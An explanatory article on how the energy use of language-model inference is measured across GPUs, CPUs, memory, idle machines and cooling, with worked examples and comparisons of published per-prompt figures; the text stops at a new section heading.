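# The energy and environmental footprint of generative AI inference: how it is measured across GPUs, CPUs and memory, and what the figures mean

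## How a language model is served and where the electricity goes

A generative AI model produces text, images or video after learning patterns from very large collections of examples. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, as when a person types a question into ChatGPT or Gemini and a server in a data centre computes the reply. Most of the electricity powers the graphics processing units (GPUs), or similar chips, that do the model's arithmetic. Some goes to the rest of the computer, to idle machines kept ready for more traffic, and to cooling the building. The environmental footprint also includes carbon emissions, water consumption and the manufacture of the hardware.

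Data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). AI-focused data centres used a minority of that, but their consumption grew by 50% in the year, compared with 17% for all data centres. Working out how much a single reply contributes requires knowing what happens inside the server.

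### The path of one request

A request is one prompt and the model's complete reply to it. It goes to a server whose main parts are the host, a conventional computer with a central processor (CPU) and main memory (DRAM), and the accelerators, which are GPUs or, at Google, the company's own TPU chips. The CPU splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and schedules the request for a GPU. Pictures and video need more preparation because the CPU must first cut them into tiles of pixels. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 models on two generations of Nvidia GPU. They found that with a small model and video input, this preparation became the bottleneck and left the GPU underused.

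The GPU then runs the first phase, prefill, in which it processes the whole prompt at once. For every token, each layer of the model computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that the model uses to produce later tokens. The GPU stores them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Because all the prompt's tokens are available at the start, the work consists of multiplying large matrices, which GPUs do very efficiently, and the speed of prefill is limited by how fast the GPU can do this arithmetic.

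Decode, the second phase, produces the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through the model. On each pass, the GPU fetches the weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the KV cache from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the chip. It does rather little arithmetic on them, so memory traffic limits the speed of decode. *HAWK* (2026), a paper on dividing this work between two kinds of chip, reports that with 32 requests in decode together, the GPU's matrix circuits were only 22% to 35% busy in the two operations it lists.

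*The Cost of Context* (2026) gives the usual account, that prefill draws high power for a short time and decode draws lower power for a long time. The *HAWK* measurements qualify this slightly, because power at the GPU board did not closely follow how efficiently the chip was computing. A GPU in decode can therefore draw substantial power while much of its arithmetic hardware is idle.

*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that, in ordinary chat, decode used most of the energy and prefill a negligible amount, with the total rising almost linearly with the number of output tokens. Prefill is negligible only when prompts are short. The same study found that prefill takes longer than decode past a certain input length, and Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), using *TokenPowerBench*, a tool for measuring the power use of language models, found that long prompts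 raise prefill's share of the energy. Prefill therefore accounts for a larger share of the energy when someone pastes in a contract and asks for a one-line answer than when someone types one line and asks for an essay.

The KV cache grows with every token, and its size is easy to work out. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, and in each layer the key and the value for one token come to 1,024 numbers apiece. At two bytes a number:

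2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

Each token in a conversation takes up about a third of a megabyte of memory, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens needs 3.3 gigabytes. The model's weights take another 140 gigabytes. Two Nvidia H100 GPUs have 160 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in total, which leaves room for about six such conversations. Operators therefore spread a model of this size over more GPUs or store its numbers in a more compact format.

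### Power, energy and batching

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is measured in joules, and a device running at one watt for one second uses one joule. A watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules, enough to run a 100-watt television for 36 seconds. In tests by Chung and colleagues, the average reply in a text conversation took 184 joules of GPU energy, or about 0.05 Wh.

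People often confuse power with energy when they compare chips. The IEA puts Nvidia's 2020 generation at around 400 watts per chip and the current one at 1,000. If the newer chip takes one second to finish a job that took the older one four, it uses 1,000 joules where the older one used 1,600.

A GPU draws static power whenever it is on, and extra dynamic power when it computes and moves data. Suppose a GPU has 300 watts of static power and adds 400 watts of dynamic power when fully busy. A job that keeps it fully busy for 10 seconds uses 7,000 joules. If the data arrive at half the speed, the same work takes 20 seconds. The dynamic energy is still 4,000 joules, but the static energy doubles to 6,000, so the job uses 10,000 joules.

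Decode keeps the GPU only partly busy in this way, and batching is the main remedy. When the GPU processes many requests together, one fetch of the weights serves them all, as *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) explains. Modern serving software lets requests join and leave the batch as they start and finish. In tests by Chung and colleagues, larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five, with the gain levelling off as the GPU filled up. However, each request in a batch still needs large reads from its own KV cache, according to *RAPID-Serve* (2026).

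Larger batches make users wait longer between tokens, but memory limits batch size more strictly. On a single B200, the newer of the two GPUs they tested, Chung and colleagues could run Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, with 512 chat requests at once. They could run at most 128 when the model answered graduate-level science questions, which took about 7,000 tokens a reply, compared with about 600 for chat. Long replies fill the HBM with KV cache, so the batch shrinks and each token takes more energy.

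The energy used for one reply therefore depends on how many other requests share the GPU at that moment, and any figure for a single request relies on a rule for dividing the batch's energy among its requests.

### From the server to the building

The host draws power for as long as the GPUs work. Providers also keep machines in reserve for traffic spikes and failures elsewhere, as *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out. The chips in these idle machines still draw static power, and the service needs the machines to stay fast and reliable. Whether a published figure includes them depends on its measurement boundary, the list of equipment and activities whose energy it counts.

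Data centres also use electricity for cooling and power conversion. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.6, the building uses another 0.6 Wh for every watt-hour the servers use. The IEA gives a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large facilities and 1.5 to 1.7 for older or company-run sites, and Google reports a fleet average of 1.09. Lowering PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts total energy use by a quarter for the same computing.

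PUE measures only the building's efficiency. An idle GPU counts as computing equipment, so a hall full of idle GPUs can have an excellent PUE.

### Training and inference

Researchers came to inference late. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) cites a review of 98 papers that modelled AI's energy use between 2015 and 2022, of which only 17 treated inference separately. Training was the obvious target: a single, enormous, countable event. Inference is small each time but recurs with every use, and *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) sets out the comparison as a crossover point, the day on which cumulative inference has used as much energy as training did. With a constant number of requests:

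days to crossover = training energy ÷ (requests per day × energy per request)

Assume that training a model uses 50 gigawatt-hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the model then answers 2.5 billion prompts a day, the number the IEA cites for ChatGPT in mid-2025. At 0.3 Wh per prompt, inference overtakes training in total electricity use after 67 days. At 3 Wh, it takes less than a week. The time is inversely proportional to the energy per prompt, which is the most disputed of these figures.

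The popular claim that inference accounts for 90% of AI's energy is poorly supported, because it derives from a seller's upper bound on customers' spending in the years before chatbots. Niu and colleagues put the share at "more than 90%" and cite a 2019 Amazon Web Services (AWS) document, *Deliver High Performance ML Inference with AWS Inferentia*. Inferentia is a chip that Amazon designed for inference and rents out. When Andy Jassy, then the head of AWS, announced the chip, he said that inference can drive up to 90% of the *compute costs* of machine-learning applications (AIwire, 2018). Two years later a spokesperson said that customers spend up to nine dollars on inference for each dollar on training (AIwire, 2020). The AWS product page, *Amazon EC2 Inf1 Instances*, gives the figure as "up to 90% of the infrastructure spend". *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* repeats the claim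 in 2026 as 80–90% of "all AI computing power".

Better evidence exists, but it measures computing capacity or spending rather than electricity. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing capacity about evenly between research and inference, and that research had the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also estimates from press reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so inference was 40% of the combined spending. Estimates for 2024 vary widely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) starts from a split in which 40% of computing goes to training, and mentions a rival model that uses 90%.

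These companies build frontier models. Many other firms only run models that someone else trained, and nearly all of their computing is inference, so inference's share across the industry is probably higher than in the leading laboratories. The IEA wrote in 2026 that the balance of energy use had shifted "decisively" to inference, but gave no percentage. Inference is very likely the larger part by now, though nobody has shown that it is nine-tenths.

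### Societal cost and a disputed number

A societal cost is a cost that falls on people other than the provider and the user. Examples are greenhouse gas emissions, water that a data centre evaporates in a basin where others need it, and air pollution from power stations and from the gas generators that some developers are now installing on site. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of these on-site generators by 2030, mostly in the United States. The provider's electricity bill is not a societal cost, because the provider pays it and recovers the money from customers.

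The most contested societal cost is higher electricity bills for people living near data centres. Slides for the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) compare electricity prices with demand from 2019 to 2024 across American states, Europe and Asia. They conclude that growing demand does not necessarily raise prices, but warn that data centres pose particular difficulties. The effect depends heavily on location, since data centres use 20% to 30% of the electricity in some places where they cluster. The same amount of energy can therefore do quite different amounts of harm in different places, so energy per request is only a starting point for calculating societal cost.

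Even that first term is uncertain. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that public figures for energy per query differ by more than an order of magnitude. Published values for one chatbot reply range even more widely, from the 0.05 Wh of GPU energy above to almost 7 Wh, the top of one online calculator's range for a 50-token reply. Differences between models explain only part of the gap. Elsworth and colleagues compare two sets of measurements on the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, which work out at roughly 0.3 Wh and 1.7 Wh per prompt.

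## How the power of GPUs, CPUs and memory is measured

Any measured energy figure for a chatbot reply comes from a sensor somewhere between the GPU and the wall socket. The sensor may misread the power or miss changes in it, and it covers only the equipment on its own supply line. On long runs, coverage matters far more than accuracy. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several instruments running side by side on a server with two of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and found that the GPUs' own readings missed 41% to 45% of the energy. Leaving out that much energy changes a figure by less than a factor of two, so it cannot by itself explain the more than fivefold gap between the two Llama 3.1 measurements.

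| Instrument | What it covers | What it leaves out | How often it updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU sensor, read through NVML, nvidia-smi or DCGM | The whole GPU board, including HBM | The rest of the server | About every 100 milliseconds on recent Nvidia cards |
| RAPL counters in the CPU | The CPU package, and DRAM on some processors | GPUs, disks, network cards, fans, power supply losses | About every millisecond |
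| IPMI or Redfish, through the server's management controller | The whole server, sometimes with separate readings for parts | Equipment outside the server | From every second to every few minutes |
| Rack power meter | Everything plugged into it | Cooling and power conversion elsewhere in the building | Depends on the meter |

### The GPU's own sensor

The power sensor on Nvidia's recent GPUs is a tiny resistor on the supply line. The voltage across the resistor gives the current, and current times supply voltage gives power. Programs read the result through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML). The command-line program nvidia-smi and Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which collects readings from many machines, both use NVML. All of them depend on the same sensor, so agreement between them does not show that the sensor is accurate.

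The GPU's power reading covers the whole board, including its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so adding HBM power to that reading counts it twice. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) also recorded memory power separately on Nvidia's H100 and H200, and treated the total as the sum of memory power and the power used by everything else.

The Boettiger Lab, a research group that runs language models on its own machines in Berkeley, uses DCGM to track GPU power on a dashboard. The dashboard collects readings every 30 seconds and assigns each machine's total to the model it is serving. It leaves out the CPU, DRAM and cooling. The 30-second interval works well for a daily average, but a five-second request will usually fall between two readings.

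### From power to energy

Energy is the sum of the power readings, each multiplied by the time until the next one:

energy = Σ (power reading × interval)

If a GPU draws 600, 580 and 620 watts in three readings taken a tenth of a second apart, it has used about 60 + 58 + 62 = 180 joules. This method works well only if the power changes little between readings.

Take a GPU that idles at 100 watts and draws 600 watts while it answers a request lasting a quarter of a second. The request really uses 600 × 0.25 = 150 joules. Suppose the sensor gives a new reading every tenth of a second, and each reading is an average over the whole previous second, as it is by default on the H100. A tenth of a second into the request, the average contains 0.1 seconds at 600 watts and 0.9 seconds at 100 watts, so the GPU reports 150 watts. The next reading is 200 watts. The program averages the two and multiplies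 by the duration:

175 W × 0.25 s = 44 joules

The result is less than a third of the true figure. The missing energy appears in the next second's readings, when the program has stopped recording or has started on the next request. For a ten-second request at the same power, this lag causes the measurement to miss about 250 of 6,000 joules, an error of 4%.

Recording for too long causes the opposite error. In *Verified Instruction-Level Energy Consumption Measurement for NVIDIA GPUs*, Arafa, ElWazir and colleagues (2020) ran a monitor in the background during a 0.28-second calculation, and the power stayed above its resting level for 22 seconds. Their measurements best matched a hardware meter when the program started and stopped the recording exactly with the calculation.

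### Testing nvidia-smi against a meter

Nvidia used to state that its power readings were accurate to within 5 watts. *Part-Time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested this claim on more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations. The researchers wrote a program that switched a GPU between high and low power at set intervals, and compared the nvidia-smi readings with that known pattern. For the cards they had physical access to, they also fitted an external meter between the power supply and the card and read it 5,000 times a second.

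The error in the GPU power readings was proportional to the power, mostly within 5% either way. At 700 watts, the maximum for an H100, 5% is 35 watts. The error differed between cards of the same model, with no pattern by manufacturer. The likely cause is ordinary variation in the resistors. On any one card, however, the readings followed the true power in an almost perfectly straight line. A 3% saving measured on one GPU after a software change is therefore credible, but a 3% difference between two GPUs may come entirely from their sensors. Nvidia's documentation now gives the error as 5%, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026).

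Timing caused much larger errors. On the A100 and H100, the sensor produces a reading every 100 milliseconds but averages only 25 milliseconds of that interval, so it measures only a quarter of the running time. The older V100's sensor measures half. The H100's default reading smooths these samples over a second, while its "instant" option returns the 25-millisecond average. When Yang and colleagues ran the same short program four times on an A100, nvidia-smi gave readings from 80 to 200 watts.

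This could cause the sensor to miss a language model's prefill altogether. Suppose a request draws 700 watts for 60 milliseconds of prefill and 300 watts for 190 milliseconds of decode, a total of 99 joules. If the sensor's first window opens as the request starts, the instant readings are 700, 300 and 300 watts, and the estimate is 108 joules. If the first window opens 70 milliseconds later, every reading is 300 watts and the estimate is 75 joules. The user cannot control when the window opens.

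Yang and colleagues propose a procedure to get round this:

1. Repeat the work 32 times, or for at least five seconds. On cards that sample only part of the time, insert eight short pauses so that the sensor catches different parts of the work.
2. Do this four times, with a random delay between trials.
3. Discard the readings from while the power was still rising, and shift the rest back in time to allow for the averaging.

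On nine test programs, this cut the average energy error from 39% to 5%. The remaining error matched each card's own proportional error, which only calibration against an external meter can remove.

A busy server answers requests for minutes at a time, so measuring it already resembles the repeated runs in this procedure. Over thousands of readings, the windows fall at random points in the work, so the errors should largely cancel. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, although they trained small image models rather than running chatbots. They attached a calibrated meter to the power supplies of a server with four H100s. Over stretches of training that averaged about 12 seconds, NVML's energy figures had a correlation of 0.99 with the meter's.

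The results were much worse when the software launched nvidia-smi for every reading instead of calling NVML directly. The correlation over the same kind of stretch fell to 0.64. In 39% of the stretches, the software collected ten readings or fewer when it should have collected more than a hundred. The correlation over complete training runs was barely affected, but the nvidia-smi totals were still too low by a median of 8.3 Wh, when the median run used 67 Wh.

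### Newer GPUs and the energy counter

Newer chips have not clearly fixed the sampling gap. Yang and colleagues found that the GH200, which combines an H100-generation GPU with an Arm CPU, sampled GPU power for only 20 of every 100 milliseconds and CPU power for only 10. Its "instant" reading also included the CPU, and probably the DRAM, although the reading's name suggests GPU power alone. Adding a separate CPU figure to it would count the CPU twice.

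Van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025), in *PowerSensor3*, tested a workstation card, the RTX 4000 Ada, with an external sensor they built from less than €100 of components. The sensor takes 20,000 readings a second. NVML's instant reading agreed reasonably well with it on the general level of power, but updated only about ten times a second and missed the dips between bursts of work. Its one-second average was useless for their two-second test. By contrast, the built-in sensor on an AMD W7700 followed the external one closely. Researchers have studied AMD's data-centre chips much less. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) is, by its own account, among the first works to examine the on-chip and off-chip sensors of the MI250X and MI300 together.

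There is little evidence on Blackwell. Luo and colleagues read the power of their two cards through NVML but had no wall meter, so their results cannot show whether the sensor now covers each whole interval.

Much recent work uses a different NVML function, which returns a running total of the GPU's energy use in millijoules. A program reads the total before and after a piece of work and subtracts to find the energy used. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) prefers this method because one-second power averages are too coarse to show short stretches of decode or the pauses while a GPU waits for its host.

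The energy counter avoids the problem of slow polling, but it may still miss power that the sensor doesn't sample. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) treats the counter as exact for measuring energy. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) calls naive use of it unreliable on the A100 and H100, because the sensor samples only about 25% of the running time. The second view is more plausible, since the counter can't add up power that was never sampled. The second paper's error figures, however, come from Yang and colleagues, who tested power readings and not the counter, so the size of the counter's own error is uncertain.

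Many researchers cannot use the counter. Nvidia provides it on data-centre GPUs and the Blackwell server cards, but *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* found it missing from the workstation and consumer cards that most university groups own. On those cards, software has to add up power samples instead.

### RAPL: the CPU and its memory

For the CPU, the usual source is Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), a set of energy counters that Intel introduced in 2011 together with a way for software to limit a processor's power. The counters update roughly every millisecond, according to *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (2026), so slow sampling is much less of a problem than on GPUs. One counter covers the package, which is everything in the processor's socket. Another covers only the cores, which the package total already includes. Some processors also have a separate DRAM counter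 for the memory attached to them.

The first version of RAPL estimated energy by counting events inside the processor and converting the counts with a formula. *Strategies to Measure Energy Consumption Using RAPL During Workflow Execution* (2025) explains that Intel switched to measuring energy with its Haswell processors, which have built-in voltage regulators. AMD added similar counters with its Zen processors, but these resembled Intel's first version.

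*Energy Efficiency Aspects of the AMD Zen 2 Architecture* (2021) compares RAPL readings with an external power meter to determine whether the processor's energy counters measure power or model it. If the counters measured every component whose power varies, a given RAPL reading would always correspond to the same power at the wall, whatever program was running. On Zen 2 the relationship depended on the program, so the readings came from a model. They were also well below the external meter's and captured only part of the energy used by memory traffic. These results apply to one AMD generation, and later ones may be more accurate.

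Most modern Intel processors have RAPL's DRAM counter, but AMD's Zen 2 processors do not. On Intel servers the counter can report real measurements, while on desktop processors it has tended to report estimates. Its accuracy varies with the machine and the make of memory, and is highest when the memory is busy. In a GPU server the DRAM is often nearly idle, because the model sits in the GPUs' own memory, so the counter is at its least accurate. The absolute error is small, though, because the DRAM draws little power. Luo and colleagues recorded only about 14 watts of DRAM power in a server drawing 1,400.

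They also compared RAPL's CPU readings with those from the server's management controller and found differences of only 0.1% to 0.6%. This suggests the readings are consistent, but it is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because the controller may get its CPU figure from the same on-chip data.

### The whole server

GPU and CPU counters together still omit fans, disks, network cards, voltage regulators and the losses in the power supply. Kocher and colleagues estimated this missing power for their four-GPU server by subtracting what RAPL and the GPU sensors reported from the meter's reading. The difference was 783 watts at idle and 941 watts while a program stressed the CPU and memory as hard as possible, so a constant correction measured at idle would have been too low under that load.

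Most servers can capture this missing power through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that monitors the machine's health. Administrators can query it through an interface called IPMI or its web-based successor, Redfish. Chameleon (2024), a testbed for computer science research, advises its users to combine the controller's whole-server readings with RAPL's readings for individual components.

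The controllers vary in speed and quality. Luo and colleagues took readings every second, but Kocher and colleagues put the usual rate at one every five minutes. CNCF's *The road to Scaphandre v1.0* (2023) reports that further tests suggest some vendors' whole-server figures aren't real measurements, although they seem to be at first.

A rack power meter measures power at the plug, so it includes losses in the power supply and doesn't rely on sensors inside the server. It gives one total for everything on the circuit. *TokenPowerBench*, built by Niu and colleagues, combines measurements at all these levels, taking GPU power from NVML or DCGM, CPU and DRAM power from RAPL, and the total from IPMI or a rack meter. It timestamps each reading and labels it as prefill or decode, depending on which phase the model was in.

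The labels are reliable for long prompts and large batches, but not for a single short prompt, because prefill may finish between two GPU sensor readings.

### What software assumes when a sensor is missing

CodeCarbon is a widely used open-source package that estimates the electricity use and emissions of a running program. Where energy counters exist, it subtracts successive readings, taken every 15 seconds by default. The interval matters little because the counters keep accumulating between readings. Reading RAPL can require administrator rights, which cloud users often lack. Without RAPL or an equivalent, CodeCarbon multiplies the CPU's rated power by its load, or uses a constant. Without a supported GPU library, it does not count the GPU at all.

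By default, CodeCarbon estimates memory power with a rule of thumb, even on machines that have a DRAM counter. The rule used to be 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes, so CodeCarbon assumed 750 watts for the 2,000 gigabytes in Kocher and colleagues' server. Kocher and colleagues put the real figure at 12 watts, which looks low because Luo and colleagues recorded slightly more for about an eighth as much memory.

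Even so, CodeCarbon's total for the server was only 10.3% below the meter reading. Its inflated 750-watt memory estimate made up for most of the power used by fans, regulators and other parts that it doesn't count. CodeCarbon's current version assumes 5 watts per memory module and estimates the number of modules from the total memory size. With 128-gigabyte modules, that would give the same server 16 modules and 80 watts. The memory estimate would be much better, but the total would be about 670 watts further below the meter reading.

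Zeus is a more specialised open-source tool that reads GPU energy through NVML. *Kareus* (2026), a system for reducing the energy used in training, uses Zeus and repeats each piece of work for five seconds, because NVML updates only about every 100 milliseconds. It then lets the GPU cool for five seconds, to below 32°C, because a hot chip draws more power and one test would otherwise affect the next. But GPUs in busy data centres run much hotter, so energy figures measured this way are probably a little low.

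### Assigning the CPU's energy to one program

RAPL measures the energy used by the whole processor and cannot separate the model's share from that of other programs. Scaphandre, another open-source tool, divides that energy among programs in proportion to the CPU time each has used, according to e-INFRA CZ, the Czech research computing infrastructure. The operating system records this time in small units called jiffies. If the CPU used 1,000 joules and the model's server had 30% of the CPU time, Scaphandre assigns the server 300 joules.

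Allocating energy in proportion to CPU time is imprecise because equal time doesn't mean equal energy. A program that only checks whether the GPU has finished is assigned the same energy per jiffy of CPU time as one doing heavy arithmetic. The total being divided also covers different components on different machines, because Scaphandre uses RAPL's platform-wide counter where there is one and otherwise adds the package and DRAM counters.

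In *The Price of Prompting*, Husom, Goknil and colleagues (2024) developed MELODI, which measures the energy use of language models with Scaphandre for the CPU and nvidia-smi for the GPU. Nothing else may run on the GPU during a test, because nvidia-smi cannot separate one program's power use from another's. Husom and colleagues found that the monitors needed time to start. None of 50 runs captured the full rise in power with 0.2 seconds of extra monitoring before and after a request, but all of them did with 0.5 seconds. The team also keeps recording for 0.2 seconds after the reply, since the GPU's power takes a moment to fall.

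They then compared MELODI with three other tools, using the small model Phi-2 on a laptop. Converted to joules, these are their averages per token:

| Tool | CPU energy per token | GPU energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| MELODI | 0.0002 J | 0.44 J |
| CodeCarbon | 0.50 J | 0.93 J |
| EnergyMeter | 0.29 J | 0.91 J |
| PyJoules | 0.53 J | 0.001 J |

The CPU figures differ by a factor of more than 2,000, and MELODI's is too low to be believable. A laptop GPU drawing 100 watts would take about 4 milliseconds to use 0.44 joules. Over that time, the CPU's 0.0002 joules would average a twentieth of a watt, far too little for a program that has to keep a GPU supplied with work. Husom and colleagues attribute the low figure to MELODI's precision, since the other tools also count whatever else the laptop's CPU is doing. But MELODI finds the model's processes by matching their names, so it may have missed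 the one doing most of the work.

The differences in the GPU column are harder to justify, because all four tools read the same sensor through NVML. PyJoules reported almost zero, plainly because of a software fault, and MELODI's figure was about half of CodeCarbon's and EnergyMeter's.

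## How the total is divided among GPU, CPU, memory, idle machines and cooling

The energy that a server uses is the sum of what its parts use. Niu and colleagues write it as

E_total = E_GPU + E_CPU + E_DRAM + E_others

The last term is what remains after measuring the other three: fans, disks, network cards, and losses in the power supply. A provider's total is larger still, because it includes idle machines waiting for traffic and cooling for the building. Most published measurements cover only the GPUs, so estimating a total from them means multiplying by a factor. The factors in use range from 1.25 to 2.

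### Shares inside one server

Niu and colleagues ran their models on eight linked servers, each with four H100 GPUs, two 16-core Intel Xeon processors and 512 gigabytes of DRAM. GPUs typically used over 60% of the energy, and fans only a few percent. When the team lengthened the prompts, energy per token rose in almost the same way in the GPU and whole-server readings, so the GPUs probably used most of the extra energy.

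Luo and colleagues give a fuller breakdown for their server, which has two Blackwell GPUs and two 48-core Xeons. It drew 1,406 watts on average while an open model from Alibaba, Qwen3.8-27B, worked through programming tasks:

| Part | Power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs | 785 W | 56% |
| Two CPUs | 333 W | 24% |
| Fans | about 133 W | 9% |
| Losses in the power supply and voltage regulators | about 100 W | 7% |
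| Motherboard, disks and links to the GPUs | about 41 W | 3% |
| DRAM | 14 W | 1% |

The figures for fans, losses and the motherboard are partly estimates, but their sum is not, because it is the management controller's total minus the figures for the GPUs, CPUs and DRAM.

The CPU share is surprisingly large for a job that runs mostly on GPUs. The CPUs seem to draw about half of their rated 660 watts whatever the server is doing. Luo and colleagues attribute the steady CPU power partly to the shell commands and tests the model ran between replies. But in their other measurements, when the same server answered ordinary chat requests without tools, the CPUs drew slightly more, 340 to 342 watts. That figure barely changed as traffic rose from one request a second to 16.

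Because the CPUs' power draw is nearly fixed, their energy per token falls as the server produces more tokens per second. At one request a second, the server produced 401 tokens a second and the CPUs used 0.85 joules per token. At 16 requests a second, it produced 1,494 tokens a second and the CPUs used 0.23 joules per token.

The shares also depend on the number of GPUs per pair of CPUs. If Luo and colleagues' server had eight GPUs with the same two CPUs, and all other energy use grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, the CPU share would fall from 24% to about 7% and the GPU share would rise to 68%. This may be why Niu and colleagues, who used four GPUs per server, found a larger GPU share. A percentage measured on one machine may not apply to another with a different configuration.

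### Google's production measurement

Laboratory servers have no spare machines and usually no cooling bill. Elsworth and colleagues measured the servers that were answering the public's prompts to Google's Gemini Apps in May 2025, so their figures include both. The method has five steps:

1. List every model that serves the app, including the supporting models that rank answers, classify prompts and route them.
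2. Find the machines running those models and read the power at their power supplies. Each machine has one tray for the host and one or more trays of accelerators, with separate readings.
3. Record how long each machine was allocated to the model and how much of that time it spent idle.
4. Add up the energy and split it with the formulas below.
5. Divide each part by the number of prompts over the same period, which is at least a day.

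The formulas use hourly average power, where P_total is the sum of P_host and P_accel. Summed over machines and hours:

- total = P_total × t_total × PUE
- overhead = P_total × t_total × (PUE − 1)
- idle = P_idle × t_idle
- active = total − overhead − idle
- active CPU and DRAM = active × P_host ÷ P_total
- active accelerators = active × P_accel ÷ P_total

Here is how they work for a single machine and hour, with invented numbers. For 45 minutes the machine answers prompts, and its accelerators draw 2,400 watts and its host 600. For the other 15 minutes it is idle, and they draw 600 and 400. The hourly averages are 1,950 watts for the accelerators and 550 for the host, or 2,500 together. At a PUE of 1.1:

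- total = 2,500 × 1 × 1.1 = 2,750 Wh
- overhead = 2,500 × 1 × 0.1 = 250 Wh
- idle = 1,000 × 0.25 = 250 Wh
- active = 2,250 Wh
- active CPU and DRAM = 2,250 × 550 ÷ 2,500 = 495 Wh
- active accelerators = 2,250 × 1,950 ÷ 2,500 = 1,755 Wh

If the machine answered 10,000 prompts in that hour, each took 0.275 Wh. The total is exact, but the formula slightly overstates the host's active energy. The host used 600 W × 0.75 h = 450 Wh while active, and the formula gives 495 Wh because the hourly averages include the idle quarter-hour, when the host takes a larger share of the power. Idle energy was a tenth of Google's total, so the error there is probably small.

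Elsworth and colleagues report the result for the median text prompt. They also calculated a narrow figure, meant to resemble a typical benchmark, that counts only the accelerators in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt.

| Part | Narrow figure | Full figure | Share of full figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.10 Wh | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Active CPU and DRAM | 0.04 Wh, not counted | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
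| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh, not counted | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.01 Wh, not counted | 0.02 Wh | 8% |
| Total | 0.10 Wh | 0.24 Wh | |

The gap between Google's figures of 0.10 and 0.24 Wh has two causes. Measuring the whole fleet instead of only the best data centres raises the accelerators' energy from 0.10 to 0.14 Wh, a factor of 1.4. Widening the measurement boundary to include the host, idle machines and building overhead raises the total from 0.14 to 0.24 Wh, a factor of 1.7. Counting everything at only the best sites would have given about 0.17 Wh.

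Elsworth and colleagues attribute the factor of 1.4 to better use of the machines, though newer chips at some sites may also contribute. This shows how the idle row can mislead, since it counts only time when a machine is doing nothing. A machine that runs all hour with half-empty batches is never idle, so the energy it wastes appears in the accelerator row.

Elsworth and colleagues exclude the user's phone or laptop and the internet connection that brings the prompt to Google, because Google doesn't control them. They also leave out the network inside the data centre, which they treat as negligible for a text prompt, and leave training and data storage to other work.

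### From a GPU reading to a total

Dividing the full figure by the accelerators' energy gives a multiplier of 1.72 before rounding, which is the product of about 1.43 for the host, 1.10 for idle machines and 1.09 for the building. Other multipliers are mostly assumptions. Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, a public ranking of models by energy use, measures GPUs and suggests adding 30% for the CPU and memory, then multiplying by a PUE of 1.2. *MIT Technology Review* doubled the GPU figures from an earlier benchmark by Chung's group. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026), on the energy effects of shortening prompts, adds 15% for the CPU, 8% for DRAM and 2% for storage and networking.

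| Source | Rest of the server | Idle machines | Building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues (measured) | 1.43 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.72 |
| Luo and colleagues (measured) | 1.70 to 1.79 | not covered | not covered | |
| AI Energy Score (suggested) | 1.30 | not covered | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (assumed) | 1.25 | not covered | PUE of the site | 1.25 × PUE |

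On Luo and colleagues' server, the GPUs drew 785 watts and the whole server drew 1,406. Multiplying the GPU power by 1.25 would give an estimate of 981 watts. That multiplier is based on the CPUs drawing 15% as much power as the GPUs and the DRAM 8%, but on this server the CPUs drew 42% and the DRAM 2%.

Multiplying an NVML reading by 1.72 probably gives too low a total, because the multiplier is based on Google's accelerator readings, which cover more hardware. Google measures at the power supply of the accelerator tray, so its readings should include the tray's voltage regulators, any fans and the links between chips, while NVML covers only the GPU board. Luo and colleagues' ratio of about 1.75 does start from NVML, and applying Google's factors for idle machines and the building raises it to 2.1. For a server with only two GPUs, *MIT Technology Review*'s rough doubling is therefore closer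 than 1.25. For a well-run fleet with many accelerators per host, a multiplier between 1.7 and 2 seems reasonable.

### An early breakdown: BLOOM in 2022

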